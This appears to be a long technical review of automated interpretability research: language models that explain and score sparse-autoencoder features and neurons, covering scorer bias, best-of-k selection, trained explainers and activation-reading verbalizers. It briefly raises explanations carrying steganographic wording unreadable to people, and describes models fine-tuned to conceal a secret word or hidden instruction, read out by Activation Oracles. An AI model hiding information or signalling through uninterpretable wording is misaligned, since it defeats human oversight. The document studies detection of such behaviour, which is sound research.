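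Replacing both models raises fuzzing by 0.09. Either replacement alone adds 0.03, so if the effects simply added up, the bottom right figure would be 0.73. The extra 0.03 is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both models are large:

$$0.76-0.70-0.70+0.67=0.03$$

The medians are given to only two decimals, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.05. For detection, the same calculation gives 0.01, which could be due to rounding alone.

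An interaction like this would make sense if the larger explainer adds details that only the larger scorer can use. A weak scorer would then hide part of a strong explainer's advantage, which could make the benefit of larger explainers seem to level off sooner than it does. Claude's explanations might look no better than the 70B Llama's on fuzzing and detection partly because a 70B Llama scored them. Researchers could test this by having Claude or a newer model rescore all the explanations.

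The experiment would be cheap. At EleutherAI's July 2024 prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about a quarter of a cent to judge five texts, so judging 200 texts for each of 500 features would cost about $50 per explainer, or $150 per test for three explainers. Simulation costs much more, nearly ten cents for five texts, though 100 features might be enough for a rough comparison.

Tests that ask a model to write new texts have the same attribution problem. When EleutherAI had a model write examples from about 300 explanations, many of the explanations did not produce texts that activated the feature, and the team could not tell whether the explanations left out important context or the model wrote poor examples. Puri and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing explainers by using the same judge for all of them, but a stronger judge might have raised all the clarity scores.

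### The identical 8B rows

A number in the crossed table above may be wrong. In the 2025 paper, the 8B Llama has the same fuzzing and detection medians and ranges as explainer and as scorer. Its median simulation score is also 0.26 in both roles, but the range is 0.23 to 0.30 as explainer and 0.25 to 0.31 as scorer, so the simulation results do seem to come from separate runs.

The simplest explanation for the six matching figures is that both tables report the same run. Two different experiments could produce the same median by chance, but they are much less likely to match on six figures.

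The 2024 version lists the same fuzzing and detection figures in a row for the 8B model as explainer, followed by a separate row for the 8B model as both explainer and scorer. The figures therefore presumably come from a run with the 8B model as explainer and the standard 70B Llama as scorer. If the authors copied a row by mistake, the scorer table probably has the wrong figures. The 2025 appendix has other slips in its passage on scorers, which calls them "explainer" models and refers to a "Llama 80b".

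If that is what happened, the 0.06 gain from a larger explainer stands, but no figure supports the matching gain from a larger scorer. The only supported scorer gain is 0.03, when the 70B Llama replaces the 8B Llama as scorer of the 8B model's explanations. Dividing the total gain of 0.09 between explainer and scorer requires the missing score for 70B explanations with an 8B scorer. If it were 0.73, the effects would add up, with 0.06 due to the explainer and 0.03 to the scorer. If it were 0.70, the interaction calculated above would be real.

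Some evidence supports the lower figure. Paulo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a smaller scorer lowers scores about as much as a smaller explainer does, so the published figure could be roughly right even if it came from the wrong run.

### Whether scorers rate their own family higher

A scorer might also give higher scores to explanations from its own model family. Models with the same developer and similar training data may use words in similar ways, so a Llama scorer could interpret a Llama explanation more accurately than an equally good one from Claude. This bias would especially distort comparisons between families, including every comparison of an open Llama with a larger closed model.

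The crossed design can detect it if two families each take both roles. Let $s_{AB}$ be the average score when a model from family $A$ explains and one from family $B$ scores. The own-family advantage is

$$\tfrac12\big[(s_{AA}-s_{BA})+(s_{BB}-s_{AB})\big]$$

The difference in the first round brackets is how much higher scorer $A$ rates its own family's explanations than the other family's, and the second is the same difference for scorer $B$. If family $A$ simply writes better explanations, the first difference rises and the second falls by the same amount, so the advantage cancels out.

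The 2025 tables give fuzzing scores for three of the four explainer-scorer pairings of Llama 70B and Claude. The Llama scorer gave 0.76 to Llama's explanations and 0.75 to Claude's, and the Claude scorer gave 0.76 to Llama's. The missing number is the Claude scorer's score for Claude's own explanations. A score much above 0.75 would be evidence of an own-family advantage.

The Llama scorer's results alone don't clearly favor either explainer. It scored Llama's explanations 0.01 higher than Claude's on fuzzing and 0.01 lower on detection and simulation. But if Claude's explanations were better, near-equal scores would be a sign of bias toward Llama. The embedding model, which is neither a Llama nor Claude, scored Claude's explanations 0.03 higher, though for the reasons given above, its scores may reflect something other than explanation quality.

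Newer studies have the same gap. Van der Ben and colleagues used only Gemini Flash to score its own explanations and GPT-4o-mini's. He and colleagues evaluated explanations from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 mini, which, like GPT-5, is an OpenAI model. Claude's explanations nonetheless had higher generative accuracy in all six layers tested, while GPT-5's equalled or beat them on the input score in five. A strong general bias towards OpenAI's explanations should have put GPT-5 ahead on both measures, but a mild one could easily go unnoticed.

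The extreme case is steganography, in which an explanation helps the scorer predict a neuron's activity through wording that people can't interpret. Atkinson and Feucht raise this as a concern about using language models as both explainer and scorer. Bills and colleagues checked for it by asking people to compare explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

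## Smaller explainers with training, more attempts or better examples

In Paulo and colleagues' tests, a 70B explainer scored 0.06 higher than an 8B explainer on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection. Researchers have also tried to improve explanations without using a larger model, by showing the explainer better examples, having it write many explanations and keeping the best one, or training it for the task. Some of the gains are as large as the gain from 8B to 70B. However, researchers have rarely given a small and a large explainer the same help, so it is often unclear whether the larger one would still do better.

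### Better examples

Paulo and colleagues changed one part of the explainer's prompt at a time, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. The table compares the effects of these changes on the median scores with the effect of explainer size.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an 8B to a 70B explainer | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| From 10 to 40 examples | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
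| From top examples to the whole activation range | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.68 |
| Adding activation strengths | 0.75 to 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.68 |
| Adding chain of thought | 0.76 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.65 |

Going from 10 to 40 examples improves fuzzing scores half as much as switching to the larger explainer does, and detection scores three quarters as much. With 60 examples, both scores are 0.01 lower than with 40, though a stronger explainer might make use of more examples.

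Better examples probably can't let a small explainer catch up with a large one. On fuzzing, the 70B model scored 0.73 with only ten examples, and also with only the top-activating ones, while the 8B model scored 0.70, presumably with the standard 40 examples from across the activation range. With the poorer examples, the 70B model led by only 0.01 or 0.02 on detection, and with ten examples it matched the 8B model on the embedding score.

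Examples from the whole range help because explanations written from the top examples are often too narrow. For one feature, the explanation from the top examples described buffers that separate or protect things, but the feature also responded to "buff" and "Buffy". An explanation based on the whole range included those cases and scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. For another feature, the whole range produced a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored close to chance. The explanation from the top examples was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on both tests. Writing one explanation from each kind of sample and keeping the higher-scoring one would have selected the better explanation in both cases.

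Part of the average gain comes from the test itself, because its texts also cover the whole range. EleutherAI explained a similar result in 2024 by saying that scores go up when the examples shown to the explainer resemble the ones in the test.

The source of the example text also matters. When Paulo and colleagues switched from web text to text closer to their SAE's training data, the share of features that never activated fell from 15% to 1%, and the share with fewer than 200 activations from 30% to 15%. Detection scores also rose by 0.02 for the features that could be explained.

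Chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer, has not helped. EleutherAI found that it made models focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations. Paulo and colleagues found that it made the pipeline much slower without significantly improving the results. Choi and colleagues found that it lowered the simulation scores of GPT-4o-mini's explanations. None of these teams used a model trained to reason at length before answering, so the findings may not apply to the many newer models that are trained this way.

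### Keeping the best of many attempts

A language model given the same examples several times can write very different explanations. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce show five explanations of one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, with simulation scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one lists word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the worst refers to "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". Picking one of the five at random would give an average score of 0.25. Picking two at random and keeping the better one would average 0.45, and keeping the best of three would average 0.61.

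Best-of-k means writing k explanations and keeping the highest-scoring one. Choi and colleagues used it to explain all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons can activate strongly in either the positive or the negative direction, so the team explained each direction separately.

They first ran the model on a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, which they divided into three equal parts. They took the excerpts with the strongest activations from the first part. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 50 explanations for each direction of 2,000 neurons. They used from 10 to 20 excerpts and changed the worked example in the prompt to make the explanations more varied.

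Ranking so many explanations requires a scorer that uses little compute. A model that is only prompted to simulate activations has to be large and needs a long prompt. Choi and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to read an explanation and a text and predict an activation from 0 to 10 at every token. Writing accurate explanations by hand for the training data is expensive, so they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen explanations, used it to find the best explanation for each of 2,000 other neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

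The average score of the best explanation rises quickly with the first few attempts and then flattens. It follows a power law with a ceiling, which has the same form as the scaling law for explainer size given earlier, with attempts in place of parameters:

$$s(k)=s_{\max}-b\,k^{-c}$$

The evidence for this curve is much better than for any curve for explainer size. Choi and colleagues fitted it to the scores for up to 25 attempts, and it correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50.

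Each doubling of k multiplies the remaining distance to the ceiling by $2^{-c}$, so it would close half of the distance if c were 1 and 29% if c were 0.5. The text of the Transluce report does not give the fitted values. If c were 0.5 and a single attempt fell 0.20 short of the ceiling, four attempts would fall 0.10 short, 16 would fall 0.05 short and 64 would fall 0.025 short. The first three extra attempts would gain 0.10, while the last 48 would gain 0.025.

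More attempts don't help if an explainer never produces the right pattern. A larger model might find patterns that a smaller one can't, but Choi and colleagues did not compare untrained explainers of different sizes, so their curves don't show whether this is true.

### Why the winner's score can be too high

Best-of-k can overstate the quality of the winning explanation, because the score used to choose it is partly luck. Suppose 25 explanations are equally good and would each score 0.50 on a very large test. On a small test, their scores might vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the highest would average about 0.60. This inflation grows with k, so it could make extra attempts look more useful than they are.

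Choi and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the best explanation on one part of their text collection, the validation texts, and reserving another part, the test texts, for scoring it again. For 100 random neurons with 25 attempts each, the two scores differed by only 0.04 on average, and the test scores were often lower. But rescoring every neuron on the test texts would have taken 116 hours of GPU time, so most of the published scores, including those used for the power law, come from the validation texts.

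To compare the model with a human, one of the authors wrote explanations for 100 neurons, and GPT-4o-mini, by then fine-tuned, wrote 25 for each. For each neuron, the comparison used the best explanation from each, chosen on the validation texts. On the test texts, the model's explanations averaged 0.61 and the human's 0.55. The human also had access to the simulator and could revise, but wrote only about three explanations per neuron, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better with the same number of attempts.

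Using separate texts doesn't remove every source of inflation in the scores. The simulator was trained on explanations much like the ones it was scoring, so it may have learned patterns in their wording that mean nothing to a person. Choi and colleagues therefore rescored both sets of explanations with a Llama 3.1 70B that had not been trained as a simulator. The explainer model's lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, with averages of 0.38 and 0.34.

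### Training on the winners

Best-of-k also produces training data. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write the winning explanation directly, a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The fine-tuned model can beat the original because it learns from the best of 50 attempts instead of a typical one. With 50 attempts, it reached a score that the original model would need about 150 attempts to match. Training also raised the fitted ceiling on the score, which more attempts could not do.

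The team then had the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini write 25 explanations per direction, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the best ones for 8,000 neurons. The Llama explainer scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but this gain was much smaller than the first.

GPT-4o-mini without extra training explains about as well as a 70B Llama, so the 8B model here outperformed a model that would normally beat it. But the 8B model was trained on 8,000 neurons instead of 2,000, and on better explanations. The simulator that scored it was also a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which may have given an advantage to explainers from the same model family. The comparison did not include a 70B model trained in the same way.

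He and colleagues used activations as the training signal. They inserted the feature's vector into the internal state of their explainer, SAEExplainer, and gave it no example texts. They first trained it to reproduce Neuronpedia's default explanations, then ran two rounds of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

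To build the pairs, the explainer writes six explanations for a feature. Another model writes four short texts from each explanation, and the explanation's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The top-scoring explanation becomes the better answer, and the worse answer is the highest-scoring explanation that scores at least 15% below it. The explainer therefore has to learn to reject descriptions that sound right but don't activate the feature strongly enough.

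For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the explainer's first description was "HTML tags and their attributes", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly enough to count. After the second round, the description named the tags for superscript text, and every test text activated the feature strongly enough. On average, the first round raised generative accuracy by 26% and the input score by 20 points in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the second round raised both a little further.

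The trained explainers outscored much stronger general-purpose models. The table compares SAEExplainer with the higher-scoring of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same layers as before.

| Subject model and layer | Generative accuracy: SAEExplainer | Better of GPT-5 and Claude | Input score: SAEExplainer | Better of GPT-5 and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, A | 46.1 | 40.0 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
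| Gemma 2 9B, B | 54.5 | 49.4 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, A | 58.4 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, B | 52.3 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, A | 53.6 | 44.4 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, B | 26.6 | 18.8 | 51.0 | 46.7 |

The lead on generative accuracy is the less convincing one because the training rewarded almost the same thing. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, but both favor explanations that let a model write strongly activating texts. The lead on the input score is under half a point in two layers, and in a third layer SAEExplainer scores lower. In a separate test, three people used each explanation to pick which of two texts activated the feature. They averaged 43.7 correct out of 50 with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 37.3 with GPT-5's.

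Rewarding activation can also lower the output score, which measures how well an explanation matches the feature's effect on what the subject model writes. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidate explanations per feature from 2 to 6 to 10, generative accuracy kept rising but the output score kept falling. They suggest that choosing for high activation favours narrower explanations. Best-of-k may have the same weakness when it selects explanations by a single score.

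The experiment can't separate the effect of a trained explainer's size from the effect of the model it explains. SAEExplainer is always a version of the subject model, because the feature's vector has to fit the explainer's internal dimensions. The 27B explainer has the biggest leads, but it only explains the 27B model, whose features were the hardest for GPT-5 and Claude to describe.

Training also uses many of the features the explainer is meant to explain. The SAE for each Gemma 2 9B layer has 16,384 features, and training used 15,000 of them, 10,000 of which already had explanations. Unless the trained explainer also works on other layers or SAEs, it would mainly improve explanations that researchers already have.

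### Explainers that revise their answers

An explainer can also use its scores to revise its explanations, without any training. Bills and colleagues reported in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds a system of this kind from several language-model agents. GPT-4o first writes a broad description of a neuron and splits it into separate conditions. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group the conditions that mean the same thing. GPT-4o then revises each group's explanation for up to five rounds. In each round, it reads the earlier explanations and their scores and writes eight new candidates, and a fine-tuned 8B simulator picks the best.

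Across three subject models and four layers of each, the revisions raised the average simulation score by between 0.05 and 0.10. Most of the improvement came within the five rounds. However, the version without revision had one attempt per group, while the full system had up to 40. Taking the best of 40 independent attempts would also raise the score, so a fair test of the feedback would compare the full system with that. Liu and colleagues describe scoring on a validation set and give no separate test scores, so some of the gain may come from choosing attempts that scored well by chance.

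Splitting a neuron's meaning can also go wrong. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an explanation by the Transluce method is a list of US cities, including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Rolla and Pullman, often with a university mentioned nearby in the text. NeuronScope's three explanations are the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. The first is much narrower than the list of cities, and the last is much broader.

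Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for all the writing and did not test a smaller or larger model. A weaker explainer might gain more from feedback because its first attempts are worse, or gain less because it can't work out what the scores imply.

### What each approach costs

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that explaining a million features would cost about $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues estimated $200 with Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing that model with an 8B one would save less than $200 per million features, which hardly justifies a 0.06 lower fuzzing score. At these prices, training a small explainer makes sense mainly if it outperforms the large one.

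Scoring explanations costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues report that fuzzing with 100 texts per feature and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer costs $676 per 100,000 features, while writing the explanations costs $20. Best-of-25 with that scorer would multiply the scoring cost by 25. If each explanation is scored only once, switching the explainer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add $320 per 100,000 features and raise the total by less than half.

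The trained simulator made best-of-25 affordable for Choi and colleagues. They spent $15,951 generating about 23 million explanations and $5,174 on simulation, a total of about $0.046 per neuron. These figures exclude the cost of collecting activations and training the models.

Each neuron has two directions, so one finished explanation cost about $0.023. At EleutherAI's prices, a single explanation from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.0034, or roughly $0.008 with prompts as long as the Transluce team's. Generating 25 explanations with a small model and ranking them cost about three times as much as generating one with a much more expensive model. These are 2024 prices, and newer models have replaced both, so the ratio may be different now.

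## Explainers that read activations directly

Explainers that work from example texts need the subject model to be run over millions of tokens for every new SAE. An activation-reading explainer gets the feature's vector instead. SAEExplainer works this way, but each version explains only the model it was made from. To test whether a larger explainer does better, researchers have to give the larger model a vector from a smaller one, so the result depends on how well they translate the vector for the larger model.

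### How a vector gets into the explainer

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector, and each layer adds to that vector. Researchers call the running total at a token the residual stream. Many SAEs find their features in the residual stream, so a feature's vector has as many entries as a token's vector (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Researchers can therefore put a feature's vector in the prompt in place of a token's vector, with ordinary words around it.

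Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use prompts such as "What does [the vector] mean at layer 12?" They insert the vector at the embedding layer, the very start of the explainer, and train the explainer to answer with the feature's description from Neuronpedia. Two other teams insert the vector later and add it to what is already there. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do so after the explainer's second layer. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do so at the layer the feature came from, and train only the layers after it. Both use essentially this formula:

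$$h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at a placeholder token, $v$ is the inserted vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Karvonen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, while Meng and colleagues set it to 0.2. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the value mattered little until they cut it to 0.01, which made the inserted vector too weak for the explainer to detect reliably.

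The formula only works if $v$ and $h$ have the same number of entries. Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 entries per token, so it can't take a vector from the 8B model as it stands. Li and colleagues put a linear projection in between, a table of learned numbers that turns 4,096 entries into 8,192:

$$v'=\Pi_\ell\,v,\qquad \Pi_\ell\in\mathbb{R}^{8192\times 4096}$$

Each projection has about 33.6 million parameters. Li and colleagues use a separate projection for each of the 31 subject-model layers in the study, which adds about a billion parameters that an 8B explainer of the same model doesn't need.

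Even when two separately trained models both use activation vectors with 4,096 entries, there is no reason for the same entry to mean the same thing in both. An explainer that isn't the subject model or a close relative of it therefore has to learn to translate the subject's activations before it can describe them.

### An 8B explainer against a 70B one

Li and colleagues tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They trained several explainers on SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B and held out 1,550 features for testing, 50 from each of the 31 layers.

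They had GPT-4.1 mini judge how closely each explanation of a held-out feature matched the feature's Neuronpedia label, and a trained simulator gave each explanation a simulation score. They also tried two kinds of vector absent from the training data. A full activation is the whole residual stream at one token of web text. An activation difference is the activation for one prompt minus the activation for a nearly identical prompt, for example with "Rome" in place of "Paris". Neither kind has labels, so only the simulator scores their explanations. All scores are out of 100, with standard errors of 1.0 or less.

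| Explainer | LM judge | Simulator | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
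| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of 5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The nearest-neighbour baseline copies the label of the training feature whose vector is most similar to the new one. The untrained Llama, which has had no fine-tuning, receives the vector at five strengths, and the best of its five answers is kept.

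Li and colleagues conclude that a model and its variants explain that model's features better than other models do, even much larger ones. The evidence for this on held-out features is weak, because the better of the two 70B explainers is only two points behind the subject model according to the judge and matches it on the simulator score.

The gap is large only on the two kinds of vector that none of the explainers had trained on. On one of these, full activations, the 70B model scores 33.8, below the nearest-neighbour baseline and below an 8B Llama with no training. A model with nine times as many parameters is unlikely to be that much worse at putting a concept into words, so it is more likely that the vector reached it in a form it could not use.

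### What could have held the 70B model back

The two 70B rows differ only in how Li and colleagues initialized the projection. They filled one with random numbers and first trained the other on web text to map the 8B model's activation at each token as close as possible to the 70B model's activation at the same token. The training raised the judge's score by 10 points and multiplied the score on full activations by 2.7. The projection's initialization alone therefore changes the result by far more than the two points separating the 70B model from the subject.

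Even the pre-trained projection may be a poor translation. As written, Li and colleagues' formula pairs layers with the same number, although the 8B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. The small model's last layer would then be paired with a layer only 40% of the way through the large one. Meng and colleagues translate vectors between models of different sizes in the same way, but they pair layers at the same relative depth because earlier work found that representations correspond best there.

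The fine-tuning method is a second possible handicap. Li and colleagues trained the 70B model only with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The 8B model did just as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, so LoRA does no harm by itself. But the 8B model had no projection, and according to a footnote, LoRA also trains only a small correction to the 70B model's projection. A rank-64 correction, for instance, could change what the projection does along only 64 of the input's 4,096 independent directions, so a random projection would stay mostly random. It would lose no information, since it maps 4,096 entries to 8,192, but the explainer would have to learn to read randomly mixed activations.

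The results also don't show whether the 70B model had enough training data. Li and colleagues varied the amount for the 8B Llama and Qwen3-8B. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its final score from the judge and Qwen reached 35%. An explainer that has to learn a translation evidently needs many more examples. They don't report results with less data for the 70B model, whose score might still have been rising when the data ran out.

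Where the vector is inserted may matter too. Karvonen and colleagues compared inserting vectors after the first and the second layer. Their 8- and 9-billion-parameter explainers trained equally well either way. For Llama 3.3 70B, inserting after the second layer gave about 10% lower training loss, and inserting after the first lowered scores on three tests by 1% to 11%. Li and colleagues insert the vector even earlier, so their set-up might suit an 8B explainer better than a 70B one.

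### Privileged access or similar activations

Llama 3 8B explains the subject's features as well as the subject itself does, which is a problem for the strict form of the hypothesis. But the two models share an architecture and much of their training, so their activations are nearly the same. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that explanation quality depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the subject's.

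They measured this for four explainers. For each feature, they took the texts that most activate it, recorded how strongly the same direction was present at each token in both models, and correlated the two patterns. They measured the 70B model through its pre-trained projection.

| Explainer | Similarity to the subject | LM judge | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
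| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

On full activations, the explainers rank in order of their similarity to the subject model. There are only four models, and similarity goes together with model family, but the ranking can be explained without any effect of size. Similarity isn't essential, though. Qwen's activations have almost nothing in common with Llama's, yet with the full training set Qwen beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 12 points on the judge's score.

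Li and colleagues list Qwen in the main text among the models that needed a projection because their width differed, but their appendix gives it a width of 4,096, the same as Llama's. Qwen therefore didn't need a projection to match the width, though one may have helped with the translation.

Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma 2 9B as the subject. The judge scored Gemma 2 9B's explanations of itself at 43.5, those by its instruction-tuned version at 57.1, and those by Llama 3.1 8B at 34.5, slightly above the nearest-neighbour baselines at 32 to 33. The instruction-tuned model's lead over the subject contradicts the strict hypothesis. Li and colleagues attribute it to abilities gained from instruction tuning, which outweighed a slight mismatch in activations. By the same reasoning, a larger explainer could also outperform the subject if its activations were close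 enough to the subject's.

In two further tasks, the explainer predicts the subject's output instead of describing features. In activation patching, researchers replace part of the subject's activations on one prompt with those from another, and the explainer predicts whether and how the output changes. For example, replacing activations from "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of" might change the answer from France to Italy. In input ablation, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that contains a hint, and the explainer predicts what the answer would be without the hint. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

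| Subject | Explainer | Patching | Patching, activation withheld | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | – | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | – | 56.7 |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it. In input ablation, the explainer reads only text, so a projection can't explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence for some kind of privileged access, but it concerns a model's knowledge of its own answers. The patching results also support privileged access, because a model predicting itself without the activation is still right more often than the other model with it. Both explainers have about 8 billion parameters, so neither task tests whether a larger model could overcome the disadvantage of predicting another model.

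### Explanations that beat the labels they learned from

Four of the trained explainers scored higher on the simulator than the labels they were trained on. The labels scored 43.3, while the subject model explaining itself scored 45.1 to 45.6 and the 70B model with the pre-trained projection scored 45.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. If one feature has a wrong label but similar features have right ones, an explainer that has learned the general relation between vectors and meanings will sometimes produce the right description anyway. Unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain the labels' lower score, because the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels.

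One feature responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained explainer described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", and the judge scored that description zero because it didn't match the label.

Li and colleagues reviewed 100 explanations that scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of the zeros to poor labels, 18% to very rare features, 11% to the judge and about 27% to mistakes by the explainer. The judge's score is therefore a doubtful way to compare good explainers, because an explainer gains points by reproducing the labels' mistakes and loses points by correcting them. So the 70B model's two-point deficit may have little to do with the quality of its explanations.

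### Verbalizers at three sizes

Meng and colleagues trained explainers, which they call verbalizers, from Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. They measured reference agreement, the percentage of features for which a judge model finds the explanation agrees with the Neuronpedia label. They had another model filter out labels that were vague or poorly supported by the example texts, which should reduce the problem that Li and colleagues found. The table shows reference agreement on 1,000 unseen features per SAE, after training on 12,000 labelled features.

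| Depth of the features in the subject | 1B | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 19.6 | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| About half | 18.7 | 29.4 | 39.4 |
| About two thirds | 8.9 | 21.9 | 40.3 |
| About 85% | 3.9 | 11.2 | 24.5 |

Agreement rises with model size at every depth, and is two to six times higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Adding training data helps less. A quarter of the way through the 27B model, going from 12,000 to 48,000 training features raised agreement from 48.1% to 52.3%. With only 1,500 features, the same model reached 36.4%, about the same as the 4B model with 24,000.

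But each verbalizer describes the features of the model it was made from, so the 27B and 1B verbalizers described different features. Meng and colleagues say that some of the trend may come from differences between the SAEs. Another of their tests shows how large such differences can be. When they gave the same 27B verbalizer features from a smaller SAE trained on the same layer, agreement rose from 52.3% to 64.4%, but on 200 features from the start of each SAE's list, agreement fell from 80.5% to 56.5%.

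They also had the 27B verbalizer describe the smaller models' features. This is closer to a test of explainer size because both explainers describe the same features. An adapter translates the vectors. Like the pre-trained projection for the 70B Llama, it is a projection trained to predict one model's activations from the other's on ordinary text. The two strict sets below contain only features whose labels passed a tougher filter.

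| Features from | Explainer | 1,000 ordinary features | 200 early features, strict | 1,000 features, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Its own 1B verbalizer | 17.6 | 35.5 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B verbalizer with adapter | 18.2 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Its own 4B verbalizer | 37.6 | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B verbalizer with adapter | 32.8 | 49.0 | 32.1 |

Meng and colleagues count the first comparison as a gain for the larger model, but the gain is small. With 1,000 features and agreement near 18%, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and with 200 features the standard error is about 3.4 points, so each of the three differences could be due to chance. For the 4B model's features, the larger explainer is clearly worse on two of the three sets.

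The 27B verbalizer had the advantage of learning from 48,000 features, while the small verbalizers learned from 24,000. But none of those 48,000 features came from the small models, and nobody tuned the adapter for writing explanations. A 27B model trained directly on the 4B model's features might do better. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration once, so we don't know how much the scores vary between runs.

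Their result nevertheless agrees with that of Li and colleagues. A larger explainer shows little or no benefit from its size when it reads a smaller model's features through a projection. It does much better reading its own features than a small model does reading its own, but in that comparison the features differ as well as the explainer's size.

### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle answers questions about activations, whereas a verbalizer only describes features. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds, none of which required labelled features. In these examples, the oracle answered questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it was given.

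Karvonen and colleagues made oracles from four models. Each oracle reads activations from its own base model or from fine-tuned versions of it. In the main tests, researchers had fine-tuned the subject model to know something it wouldn't reveal. One version of Gemma 2 9B, for instance, gives hints about a secret word without writing it. Karvonen's team collected its activations while it declined to name the word, then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

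| Oracle | How they trained it | Tests that only some oracles took |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA, about 10 GPU-hours | Topic of a harmful fine-tune: about 2 out of 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LoRA, about 12 GPU-hours | Secret word: 21%; user's gender: 97%; topic of a harmful fine-tune: about 2 out of 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA at 8-bit precision, about 90 GPU-hours | Hidden instruction: 59% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Full fine-tuning | None |

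The best earlier method that uses a model's internals found the secret word 4% of the time and the hidden instruction 52% of the time. These results show that the oracles work, but they don't show whether size helps, because no smaller oracle was tested on the same task as the 70B oracle.

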